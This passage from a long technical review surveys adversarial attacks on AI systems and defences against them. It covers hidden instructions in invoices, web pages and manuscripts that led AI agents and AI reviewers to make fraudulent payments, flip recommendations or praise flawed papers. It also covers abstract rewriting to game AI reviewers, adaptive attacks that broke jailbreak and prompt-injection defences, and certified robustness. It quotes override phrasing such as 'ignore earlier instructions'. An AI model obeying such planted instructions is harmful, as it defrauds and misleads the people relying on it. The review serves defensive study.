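Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to include in its summary an urgent task to change a supplier's bank details. An employee who followed the summary would send money to the attacker. They could check the email carefully and find nothing wrong, since the false task appears only in the summary. Barracuda did not say how widespread the phishing campaign was.

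*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two website campaigns that targeted AI agents browsing on their own, which the security company Zscaler documented in July 2026. The attackers pushed their sites up the search results so that agents would find them, and put instructions off the edge of the visible page or in metadata, which describes the page to machines. The first site posed as documentation for a programming library. It told agents that they could fix an error only by buying a $3 licence key, and explained how to pay with cryptocurrency. The second imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat it as the real site.

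Zscaler tested its own agent on both sites with 26 language models. Four made the fraudulent payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. Two others, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the fake DeBank site legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one. No model was fooled when Zscaler also supplied the genuine site.

A failure rate of 4 in 26 is much lower than the success rates of many of the image attacks on commercial models. But a website's owner can wait for thousands of agents to visit and doesn't need to know which models they use. A user might not notice a $3 payment.

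### Peer review from 2025 to 2026

The best-documented use of hidden text is in peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers before publication. Many journals forbid reviewers to give unpublished papers to a chatbot, but reviewers do it anyway. The detection company Pangram estimated that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, were written entirely by AI, and only 43% without any AI help. AI detectors make mistakes, so these figures are approximate.

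Some authors have hidden prompts in their papers to get better reviews from AI. The Guardian's *Scientists reportedly hiding AI text prompts in academic papers* traces the idea to a November 2024 social media post, in which a scientist at Nvidia suggested adding a prompt to protect papers from harsh AI reviews. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* reported hidden prompts in 17 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from 14 institutions. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) counts 18 such preprints. Many of the prompts were in white text and demanded a positive review.

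One author planned to withdraw the affected paper. Another defended the practice as a test of whether reviewers were obeying the rules, and a professor behind one of the manuscripts described it as a counter to "lazy reviewers". This defence has the same weakness as the Connecticut plaintiff's. A prompt could catch a lazy reviewer by asking for an odd phrase, but asking for praise rewards the author if the reviewer goes undetected. Lin considers the practice a new form of research misconduct.

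Conference organisers then used hidden prompts to catch reviewers who broke the rules on AI use. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the organisers of ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, hid prompts in every submitted paper instructing AI models to use certain telltale phrases. They identified hundreds of reviewers who had used AI when they were not supposed to, and rejected just under 500 papers, about 2% of submissions, over violations of the policy. The organisers of NeurIPS 2026 did something similar. One reviewer who found the hidden text assumed that the authors had put it there and at first rejected the paper.

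The ICML result is good evidence that hidden text works outside the laboratory. Hundreds of reviewers submitted reviews in which a chatbot had followed an instruction that they had not seen or had not looked for. But the instruction only asked for a particular phrase, and a model might follow it and still refuse to praise a bad paper.

*Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* (Choi, Jun and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment using one urology paper and three altered versions of it, with deliberate errors in the methods, results or discussion. Three small commercial models reviewed each version with and without a hidden sentence calling it excellent and recommending acceptance. With the hidden sentence, the share of reviews that recommended acceptance rose from zero to nearly 100%. The models also missed more errors. They found every error in the methods section 56.3%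 of the time without the hidden text, but only 25.6% of the time with it. A person who relied on such a review would get the wrong verdict and less of the information needed to question it. However, all the versions came from a single paper, and the models were already old when the study appeared.

*Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection* (Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues, 2026) tested four widely used commercial models on 180 real medical manuscripts in mid-2025. Each model first reviewed a manuscript as it was. The researchers then added white text asking for the opposite recommendation and had the model review it again. Finally, they repeated this while telling the model to disregard and report any recommendation inside the manuscript.

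| Model | Changed its recommendation | Changed it despite the warning | Reported the hidden text after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 99.4% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.8% | 85.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57.2% | 38.9% | 98.8% |

DeepSeek-V3 reported the hidden text in most manuscripts but still changed its recommendation almost every time. Detecting an instruction and resisting it are evidently separate abilities. Similarly, Codex could describe the right policy towards hidden notes but still solved the sixth question.

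Tomazini and colleagues conclude that the warning made no meaningful difference. That is true of the overall success rate, which fell only from 84.4% to 76.8%. But the models initially accepted most manuscripts, so in 643 of the 720 cases the hidden text was an instruction to reject the manuscript, which an author would never use. In the other 77 cases, it was an instruction to accept. This succeeded 58 times without the warning and 31 times with it, so the warning cut the success rate of the instruction an author would use from 75% to 40%. These numbers are small, and since the models accepted most manuscripts, some of the rejected ones might have passed a second review without any hidden text.

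Neither experiment included the leading models of late 2026, which may be harder to sway. Authors kept trying to influence AI reviewers. In October 2026, Taylor & Francis's journal *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* published an article by five researchers at Northeast Forestry University in China. *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers* (Jones, 2026) reports that the text included instructions to ignore earlier instructions, write a positive review and "avoid mentioning any negative aspects". Zeynep Arsel, a professor of marketing at Concordia University in Montreal, drew attention to the article on LinkedIn.

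Taylor & Francis retracted the article, as Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reported on 19 November. Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) adds that the authors confirmed inserting the prompt when they revised the manuscript, in white one-point type in the data availability statement. Discarding the colour and size of the letters makes such text readable to a model, and if the publisher's typesetting did this, it would also have made the prompt visible to people. Even so, nobody objected until the article had gone through the rest of the publication process. Arsel blamed reviewers who do not read papers and publishers who leave steps such as final copyediting to machines.

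Anyone who looks for hidden text can usually find it quickly. Nick Brown, who investigates problems in published research, found a separate case by opening a preprint and searching for the word "ignore". Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) explains that the authors had put the prompt inside a graph, in tiny letters the same colour as the graph. The version a journal later published did not contain the prompt.

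Hidden text is also easy to prohibit because it has no innocent purpose in a submitted paper. ICLR treats it as collusion, the computer-vision conference CVPR can reject a paper for it without review, and South Korean guidelines now ban it, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026).

### Raising an AI reviewer's score without hiding anything

An author who only improves the wording of an abstract breaks none of these rules. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how far this can raise the score an AI reviewer gives.

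They describe the attacker's problem much like a search for a perturbation. The attacker, who is the paper's author, looks for the version that the AI reviewer rates highest among those that human experts would rate about the same as the original and that read like normal scientific writing. Human judgement replaces the budget ε. The attacker has no gradient to follow and so searches by trial and error.

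A language model writes four new versions of the abstract. An AI reviewer reviews the whole paper six times with each version, because its ratings vary between attempts. The version with the highest average rating becomes the starting point for the next round if it beats the current one. After five rounds, the search has normally tried 20 abstracts and generated 120 reviews. For a ten-page conference paper, this takes about five minutes and costs about $1.

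Li and colleagues compared three ways of writing the new versions. One rephrased the abstract while keeping its exact meaning, one wrote a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and one overstated the paper's contributions. They changed nothing else, so about 96.5% of the text and every experiment and result stayed the same.

The main test used 80 papers that conferences had rejected, 40 written by people and 40 by AI systems. GPT 5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash reviewed every paper eight times with the original abstract and eight times with the new one. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the average rating rose and, according to a statistical test, a rise that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

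Attacks succeeded about 38% of the time when using the best of the three methods for each paper. Successful attacks raised scores on a ten-point scale by an average of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. On this scale, 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it. Among papers the AI reviewer had clearly rejected at first, more than half of the attacks succeeded. Writing a new abstract from a summary worked better than the other two methods.

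The real effect is well established but probably somewhat smaller than 38%, because three attempts per paper, each with up to a 5% chance of a false success, could make as many as 15% of papers succeed by luck alone. The rises of 1.31 and 0.88 are averages over the successes only. If the other papers did not change, the average rise over all papers would be roughly 0.5 and 0.3 points, which would matter mostly to papers near the threshold. Li and colleagues also report that the average rating rose at least slightly for more than 60% of papers. This is weak evidence, because even without a real effect, eight new reviews would average higher than the old ones nearly half the time, and the best of three sets would do so more often.

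The effect was weaker on 20 papers from the journal *Nature Communications*. Rewriting succeeded with four of them on Gemini 3 Flash and one on GPT 5.4 Mini, which is the number expected by chance. These papers are about twice as long, so the abstract makes up a smaller part of what the model reads.

Some of the checks support the idea that the rewriting exploits a flaw in the AI reviewer. Its scores for soundness and contribution rose more than its scores for presentation, although the experiments had not changed. The new abstracts were also no more fluent by a standard measure, and those written from a summary were slightly less fluent. Rewritten abstracts often raised the ratings given by a different model, or by the same model with different reviewing instructions, though less reliably. An author could therefore practise on a public AI service without knowing which one the conference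 uses.

However, Li and colleagues did not show the abstracts to human reviewers. They assumed that experts would rate the paper the same with either abstract. If people also preferred the new abstracts, some of the gain would come from better writing. As with sellers who reword a product description for a shopping agent, it is hard to distinguish good writing from an attack. The author's ability to test 20 versions on the judge, or on something very like it, before submitting one seems new, because nobody could ask a human reviewer for 120 reviews of the same paper.

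Some authors may benefit from similar wording without trying to. In *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) examined 99,245 articles that British universities had submitted to a national research assessment. ChatGPT gave higher quality scores to abstracts that explicitly claimed novelty in all four broad subject groups. In 30 of 34 narrower fields, the difference was larger for originality than for significance or rigour. Kousha and Thelwall acknowledge that the articles claiming novelty may be more novel, so the phrases may not have caused the higher scores.

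A journal can defend against white text by deleting it or by comparing the extracted text with the visible page. Neither step works against a rewritten abstract, because people and software receive the same words. Searching for "ignore" finds nothing, and a reviewer who reads the abstract closely will see nothing unusual. A ban would be very hard to enforce, since journals want authors to revise their abstracts and many authors already use AI to do it. The clearest evidence of an attack would be the 120 trial reviews, but the journal cannot see them because they are in the author's account with an AI company.

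## Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers attack a model throughout its training and teach it the correct answers to the attacked inputs. This changes the model, whereas deleting white text from a manuscript or compressing a photograph cleans the input but leaves the model as easy to fool as before. Few defences for image classifiers have held up as well as adversarial training under independent testing, but even the leading models fail on many attacked pictures.

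### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training examples small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each example with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget. If θ (theta) stands for the weights, the aim is to

minimise over θ the average over examples (x, y) of [ maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

with δ kept within the budget. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, which is to find the most damaging perturbation for the current weights. The minimum outside is the trainer's problem, which is to find weights that keep even this damage small. Suppose a picture has a loss of 0.1 as it stands and 2.3 after the worst allowed perturbation. Ordinary training would hardly adjust the weights for this picture, while adversarial training would treat it as a serious mistake.

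In practice, training alternates between the two problems:

1. Take a small batch of training pictures.
2. Attack each one with projected gradient descent, using the model's current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked pictures with their original, correct labels, and adjust the weights to reduce it.
4. Take the next batch and attack again from scratch, because perturbations computed for the old weights may no longer work.

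Step 3 treats each perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation changes as the weights change. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies treating it as fixed when the function is smooth and the attack finds the exact maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for neural networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily.

The attacks increase the computation needed for training. Each attack step requires one forward pass through the network for the loss and one backward pass for the gradient, which is roughly the work of an ordinary weight update. With ten attack steps and one update per batch, a one-day training run takes about eleven days. An attack step can skip the gradient with respect to the weights, which saves some work. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law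 and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the computation at nine times that of ordinary training.

Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 against a seven-step attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255. It classified 87.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. Under a 20-step attack, its accuracy fell to 45.8%. Training against one-step attacks takes less computation but failed at this budget, because the network learned to handle only those perturbations and had no resistance to projected gradient descent. Very small networks trained against projected gradient descent gave every picture the same label.

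The network resisted transferred attacks much better. It scored 86.0% against perturbations computed on an ordinary network, almost as high as without any attack, and 64.2% against those computed on a separately trained copy of itself. A seller who uses an ordinary public encoder to build an attack might therefore do badly against a robust assistant, at least until someone publishes a similar robust model.

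### How a weak defence can look strong

An attack can fail on a weak model because of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist near the input but the attacker can no longer use the gradient to find them.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the model receives it. Changing a value from 100 to 101 then has no effect, because both become 96. The gradient is zero, so projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. But changing the value from 100 to 108 turns the 96 into 112, so an attacker who is allowed to change each value by up to 8 can still cause errors. To find out which values to change, the attacker computes the gradient as if the rounding weren't there, then tests the result with the rounding in place.

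In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used this technique and others to attack nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted and that supposedly withstood white-box attackers. Seven relied on masked gradients, produced by steps like the rounding, by randomness, or by very long chains of computation. The attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partially, and reduced the accuracy of four to 0%. The other two defences used adversarial training, and the one by Mądry and colleagues kept an accuracy of 47%.

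Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs. An attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step, and an attacker who can use the gradient should do at least as well as one who can't. An attack that can change the picture by any amount should always succeed. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper by Shaham and colleagues that fails this last test. It reported 70% accuracy against an attacker who could move every pixel value by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey square, which no classifier could label correctly 70% of the time, so the attack used in the paper must have been far too weak.

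Masking can also happen by accident. If a model gives the correct label a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1, the computed gradient becomes zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published defence in which this happened for almost every pixel value. They divided all the model's scores by the same constant, which does not change the ranking of the labels, and the same attack then worked much better. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes how adversarial training with one-step attacks also sometimes leads to accidental masking.

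Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a suite called AutoAttack to make testing less dependent on the tester's skill. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step sizes, and one of these uses a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the model's scores. The third looks for the smallest change to the input that alters the predicted label. The fourth makes random changes to square patches and keeps those that help, so it needs no gradient and gradient masking cannot stop it. They tested more than 50 models from 35 papers. AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and the difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 models.

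Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, uses it to compare models, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool. But developers may design defences that happen to resist AutoAttack's four attacks, so RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which testers design for a particular defence.

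### The best scores so far

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared every adversarially trained model on RobustBench with ordinary models. The table shows the most robust model for each test. CIFAR-100 has pictures as tiny as those in CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Test and budget | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same model | Best ordinary accuracy of any model |
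|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ of 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The ImageNet budget is half the one Zhang and colleagues used for most of their attacks on shopping assistants and other commercial systems. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so higher scores may be possible. Much larger models trained on web-scale data have scored higher on ImageNet, but ordinary-sized networks have improved far less. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), mid-sized networks still score only about 50% on CIFAR-10 under strong attack.

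All four leading models use a technique from *MeanSparse* (2024), which adds a step to a network that has already had adversarial training. The step replaces any internal value close to its average with the average itself, so small changes around the average have no effect. This could also mask gradients, as rounding does, so the paper includes an adaptive attack designed to get around the step. In a test on a smaller network, this attack lowered robust accuracy more than projected gradient descent did, but the technique still gave a clear gain.

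### More computing power, and pictures that also fool people

Bartoldson and colleagues investigated how far larger models and more data could raise these scores. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million computer-generated pictures, and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E does not. The researchers also let B and E depend on the quality of the generated pictures. They used the formula to choose an efficient combination of model and dataset, and reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, a record at the time.

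The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, which is also about what the researchers estimate people score. Matching people would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations of training, or about 3,000 years of work for 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. This forecast assumes the training methods of 2024, and better methods could reduce the computation needed.

To find out why scores might level off below 100%, three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test pictures that had fooled the record model. On average, the people were 25 percentage points less accurate on these pictures than on the originals. The researchers judged 727 of these invalid, meaning that no person had confidently given the original label and at most one of the four raters had given it at all. For 39% of the invalid pictures, the model and most of the people gave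 the same wrong answer. Without the invalid pictures, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%.

Three raters from the team that built the model are too few to establish a precise human score, and the estimate of 90% assumes that people would get every other attacked picture right. The pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so 8 steps can redraw a blurry animal, which would be very hard in a large photograph. Still, if a perturbation makes both a person and a model mistake a horse for a deer, giving the job to AI has not created a new weakness.

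Later evidence suggests that robust models do not classify pictures much as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed. For example, one classifier might be confident that a picture showed a lion while the other was confident that it showed a golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The four classifiers agreed with their choices 48.6 to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance.

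The two classifiers always disagreed, so exactly one of them matched each person's choice and their average had to be 50%. That figure is therefore weaker evidence against them than it seems. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that had played no part in making the pictures. These models had learned something about how people classify pictures, but they agreed with people much less often (67.3% of the time) than people agreed with one another (81.3%).

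### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

The leading robust models are worse at classifying ordinary pictures than the best ordinary models. Part of this gap comes from differences in design, so Bunzel also compared robust models with ordinary models of the same or a closely related design. On average, the robust models scored 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 points lower on ImageNet and 17.5 points lower on CIFAR-100. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) trained the same transformers both ways on ImageNet and found a cost of about ten points. (A transformer is the kind of network behind most language models, and it also works on images.)

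Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training must reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. Bunzel cites a theoretical argument by Tsipras and colleagues that it must. In an invented example that illustrates the argument, a program can tell cats from dogs using the shape of the ears, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, and 100 faint textures. Each texture measurement averages +0.2 for cats and −0.2 for dogs, but varies randomly by about 1 from picture to picture. One texture is nearly useless alone, but the average of all 100 has the right sign 97.7% of the time. If an attacker shifts every texture by 0.4, the average for cats moves from +0.2 to −0.2, and a program that relies on textures is right only 2.3% of the time. A program that uses only the ears is right 90% of the time with or without the attack. With this data, no training method could produce a program that keeps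 the accuracy of the textures and also resists the attack.

Robustness and accuracy may not conflict on real photographs, since people classify them accurately despite small perturbations. Bunzel also cites Pang and colleagues, who argue that the two are compatible if robustness is properly defined. If robustness is defined as giving the same answer for every perturbation within the budget, a wrong answer can count as robust, as when Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5.

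The effect on ordinary accuracy also depends on the size of the budget. *RobustART* (2021) used a budget of only half a step out of 255, and found that adversarial training improved the ordinary accuracy of transformers but reduced that of convolutional networks, an older design. The loss of accuracy has also shrunk over time. By Bunzel's figures, the average ordinary accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024. The evidence indicates that current methods reduce ordinary accuracy at the usual budgets, but it doesn't show that every future method must do so.

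For a company that is rarely attacked, the loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures may outweigh the benefit of adversarial training. Suppose an ordinary model correctly classifies 99.5% of ordinary pictures and no attacked ones, while the robust CIFAR-10 record holder correctly classifies 93.6% of ordinary pictures and 75.28% of attacked ones. The robust model makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 7% of the pictures are attacked. But counting all errors equally can be misleading, because an attacker chooses which picture the model gets wrong. One forged document accepted by a bank may do more harm than a hundred mislabelled holiday photos.

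### Protection against one kind of change

In adversarial training, a model learns from the perturbations produced by the attack used in training. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on ℓ∞ perturbations, which limit how much each pixel can change, gives limited protection against perturbations measured in other ways. Larger ℓ∞ perturbations can also defeat it. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, letting the attack change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network's accuracy fell sharply soon after the attacker's limit passed 0.3.

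Two simple linear models show why protecting a model against one attack can even make it more vulnerable to another. A "broad" model adds up 100 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.01, and a "narrow" model uses a single pixel value with a weight of 0.5. Suppose they do equally well on ordinary pictures and need the same shift in score to change their answers.

| Attacker's power | Shift in the broad model's score | Shift in the narrow model's score |
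|---|---|---|
| Move every value by 8 steps | 100 × 0.01 × 8 = 8 | 0.5 × 8 = 4 |
| Move one value by 255 steps | 0.01 × 255 = 2.55 | 0.5 × 255 = 127.5 |

Training against faint changes to the whole picture would favour the narrow model, but someone could easily fool it with a tiny sticker in the right place.

The choice of network can reduce this problem. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) reports that small changes to the design and training of ImageNet models, mainly to the first layers that process the picture, improved robustness to the ℓ∞ attacks used in training. Robustness to unfamiliar kinds of attack improved even more. Developers can also train on several kinds of attack, but they have to think of each kind in advance, and Go-playing programs trained against known attacks still lost to new ones.

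### Robust image encoders

Many vision-language models use a CLIP encoder or a similar one, so a robust encoder could protect every model built on it. Two earlier methods, TeCoA and FARE, added a short period of adversarial training on ImageNet to a finished CLIP model. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead used adversarial training from the start, on about a billion captioned pictures from the web. To reduce computation, they used small pictures and two attack steps until near the end, then larger pictures and four steps. Training still took about a week on a cluster of specialised AI chips.

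They then built versions of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, with different encoders and attacked the pictures that accompanied the questions. The table shows accuracy on a standard set of questions. For the model in the last row, adversarial training continued while LLaVA learned to answer questions about pictures.

| Encoder | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
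| FARE | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| New robust encoder | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| New robust encoder, with further adversarial training | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

The new encoder did better than ordinary CLIP even without an attack, but this does not settle the dispute about accuracy, because the encoder is a larger network trained on different data and might have scored higher still with ordinary training. Its robustness is uneven. At 4/255, it identified 88% of car models but only 5% of satellite pictures, which are probably rare on the web.

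Wang and colleagues also tried to force LLaVA to produce fixed sentences, such as advice to sell one's stocks. Every attempt succeeded at 4/255 with ordinary CLIP, but only two of 60 succeeded at 16/255 with the doubly trained model. Perturbations designed for the robust models were also more noticeable, and at 16/255 some seemed to contain parts of the target sentence. A robust model can therefore also help people notice an attack, by forcing the attacker to make more visible changes.

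These tests did not include attacks like the seller's, but they show that developers can build vision-language models far more robust than the standard ones. Jia and colleagues found that commercial models were still easy to fool in August 2026.

### Language models

Adversarial training is harder to apply to text because attacks on text are much slower. An image attack in the training loop may take ten steps. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that one well-known gradient attack on language models takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a string of only 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Repeating this for every training example would take an impractical amount of computation. Developers have therefore tended to train language models on collections of attacks prepared in advance, which resembles the low-compute training that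 failed for images.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Some defences added protective instructions, some trained the model on attacks, some filtered inputs or outputs, and some relied on keeping a secret from the attacker. For each defence, the researchers chose and adapted an attack they expected to work. Some attacks used a language model to propose new wordings and improve on the most successful ones. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

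Three of the 12 defences trained models on attacks. An adaptive attack on Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, succeeded 100% of the time. StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, failed in every case tested. Against Meta SecAlign, another defence against prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2% with a fixed set of attacks to 96% with an adaptive attack. Nasr and colleagues conclude that training has produced meaningful robustness only when it searches for new attacks as the model changes, and only against the kinds of attack included in the search.

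They also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of tasks and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded every time. Simple programs find better attacks than people do when the inputs are images, so a program can supply the attacks for both training and testing. But a developer working with text who relies on automated attacks alone will miss some that a creative person would find.

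The study tested whether the defences could be broken at all, rather than how easily, so it gave its attackers ample computing power and often detailed feedback. Someone who copies a known prompt injection into a web page has neither, and the 2% result suggests that Meta SecAlign would usually stop them.

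## Certified robustness

A defence that has survived every known attack may still fail against a new one. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested failed in this way. A certificate is a proof that no change within a given budget alters the model's answer on a given input, so no future attack within that budget can succeed on that input. But current certificates for large photographs cover only very small changes, and those for language models cover only a few kinds of change.

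### What a certificate guarantees

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, define a certificate as a test with a yes-or-no result. If f is the model and x the input, the test must obey this rule:

if cert(x) = yes, then f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within the budget of x.

A "yes" from the test means that no attack within the budget can succeed, but a "no" may mean that an attack exists or only that the method could not find a proof. Researchers call such a test sound but not complete.

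In practice the system receives the picture after the attacker has altered it and has no original to compare it with, but a certificate for the altered picture is still useful. Suppose a seller alters a photograph by an ℓ2 distance of 0.3, and the system certifies that its answer is the same for every picture within 0.5 of the altered version. The original is within that distance, so it would get the same answer, and the seller has gained nothing from the change. If the system cannot certify the picture it receives, it can decline to answer.

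Surviving an attack is much weaker evidence of robustness than a certificate. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) tried to make a small network misclassify an image of a handwritten 8. They ran 200 steps of projected gradient descent from each of ten random starting points, and the network still classified the worst image they found as an 8. An exhaustive search then found an image, within the same limit on changes to the image, that the network classified as a 2. *LiST* (2026) explains that accuracy under attack sets an upper limit on true robust accuracy, while certified accuracy sets a lower limit. If a model resists known attacks on 60% of test images and has certificates for 40%, its true robust accuracy is between 40% and 60%.

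Certified accuracy counts only the inputs that a model both certifies and classifies correctly, because a certificate does not show that an answer is right. A program that calls every picture a dog, for example, would get a certificate for every picture at any budget. In one test by Zargarbashi and colleagues, a model certified 70% of ImageNet photographs but had a certified accuracy of 56%, so about 14% of the photographs had a certificate for a wrong label. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) recommends always reading certified accuracy alongside ordinary accuracy.

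### Bounding every layer's values

Interval bound propagation is the most direct way to prove that a network's answer cannot change. It starts with the range of each pixel and calculates the lowest and highest value that each part of the network could take, one layer at a time, until it has a range for the final score.

An invented example is a network with two input pixels and two neurons. The first neuron adds the pixels, and the second neuron subtracts the second pixel from the first pixel. Each neuron outputs zero if its result is negative. The score is the first neuron's output minus the second's, and the network labels the image "cat" if the score is positive.

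| | Original | Each pixel can move by 10 | Each pixel can move by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 60 | 50 to 70 | 40 to 80 |
| Second pixel | 30 | 20 to 40 | 10 to 50 |
| First neuron | 90 | 70 to 110 | 50 to 130 |
| Second neuron | 30 | 10 to 50 | 0 to 70 |
| Score | 60 | 20 to 100 | −20 to 130 |

With a budget of 10, the score is always at least 20, so "cat" is certified. With a budget of 20, the method computes a range that goes down to −20, so it gives no certificate. Yet no attacker with this budget could change the answer, because the lowest score they could reach is 20. The method gets −20 by combining the first neuron's lowest value, which requires the first pixel to be 40, with the second neuron's highest value, which requires the same pixel to be 80.

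In a deep network this slack accumulates from layer to layer, and the final ranges can become too wide to prove anything. Gowal and colleagues dealt with this by adding a term to the ordinary training loss. It penalised the network for the worst case that the ranges allowed, in which the correct label gets its lowest possible score and every other label its highest. They started with a budget of zero and raised it gradually, and the network learned weights that kept the ranges narrow. Computing the ranges takes about as much work as classifying the picture twice.

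Their 2018 results were the best at the time. On handwritten digits, certified accuracy was 92% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10 it was 32% at 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' network had kept 45.8% accuracy under attack at that budget, but that figure was not certified. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, certified accuracy was only 6% at 1/255, though random guessing would score 0.1%.

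### Limiting how fast the output can change

Another approach limits how much the score can change per unit of ℓ2 distance the input moves. This limit, K, is called a Lipschitz constant. If the score is s and the answer changes when the score reaches zero, an attacker must move the input by at least s/K to change the answer. With more than two labels, s is the margin between the top two labels' scores, as the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains.

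In the two-pixel network, the first layer multiplies every distance by √2. Replacing negative values with zero never increases a distance, and the final subtraction multiplies distances by at most √2, so the whole network has K = √2 × √2 = 2. The original score is 60, so the certified radius is 60/2 = 30. No larger radius is possible, since lowering the second pixel by 30 brings the score to zero. Moving both pixels by 20 is an ℓ2 distance of 28.3, so the Lipschitz bound certifies this case, which interval bounds could not.

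The example works so well because its first layer treats all directions alike. In most networks, multiplying the layers' constants gives far too high a figure. Ten layers that can each double some distances have a combined constant of 1,024, even if no change to the input is doubled by all ten. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids most of this problem by using orthogonal matrices, which act like rotations and leave every distance unchanged. Earlier work also used them, but learning them took so much computation that most of these networks had no more than 32 million weights. The team found a way to keep the matrices orthogonal during training with less computation, and reached two billion weights.

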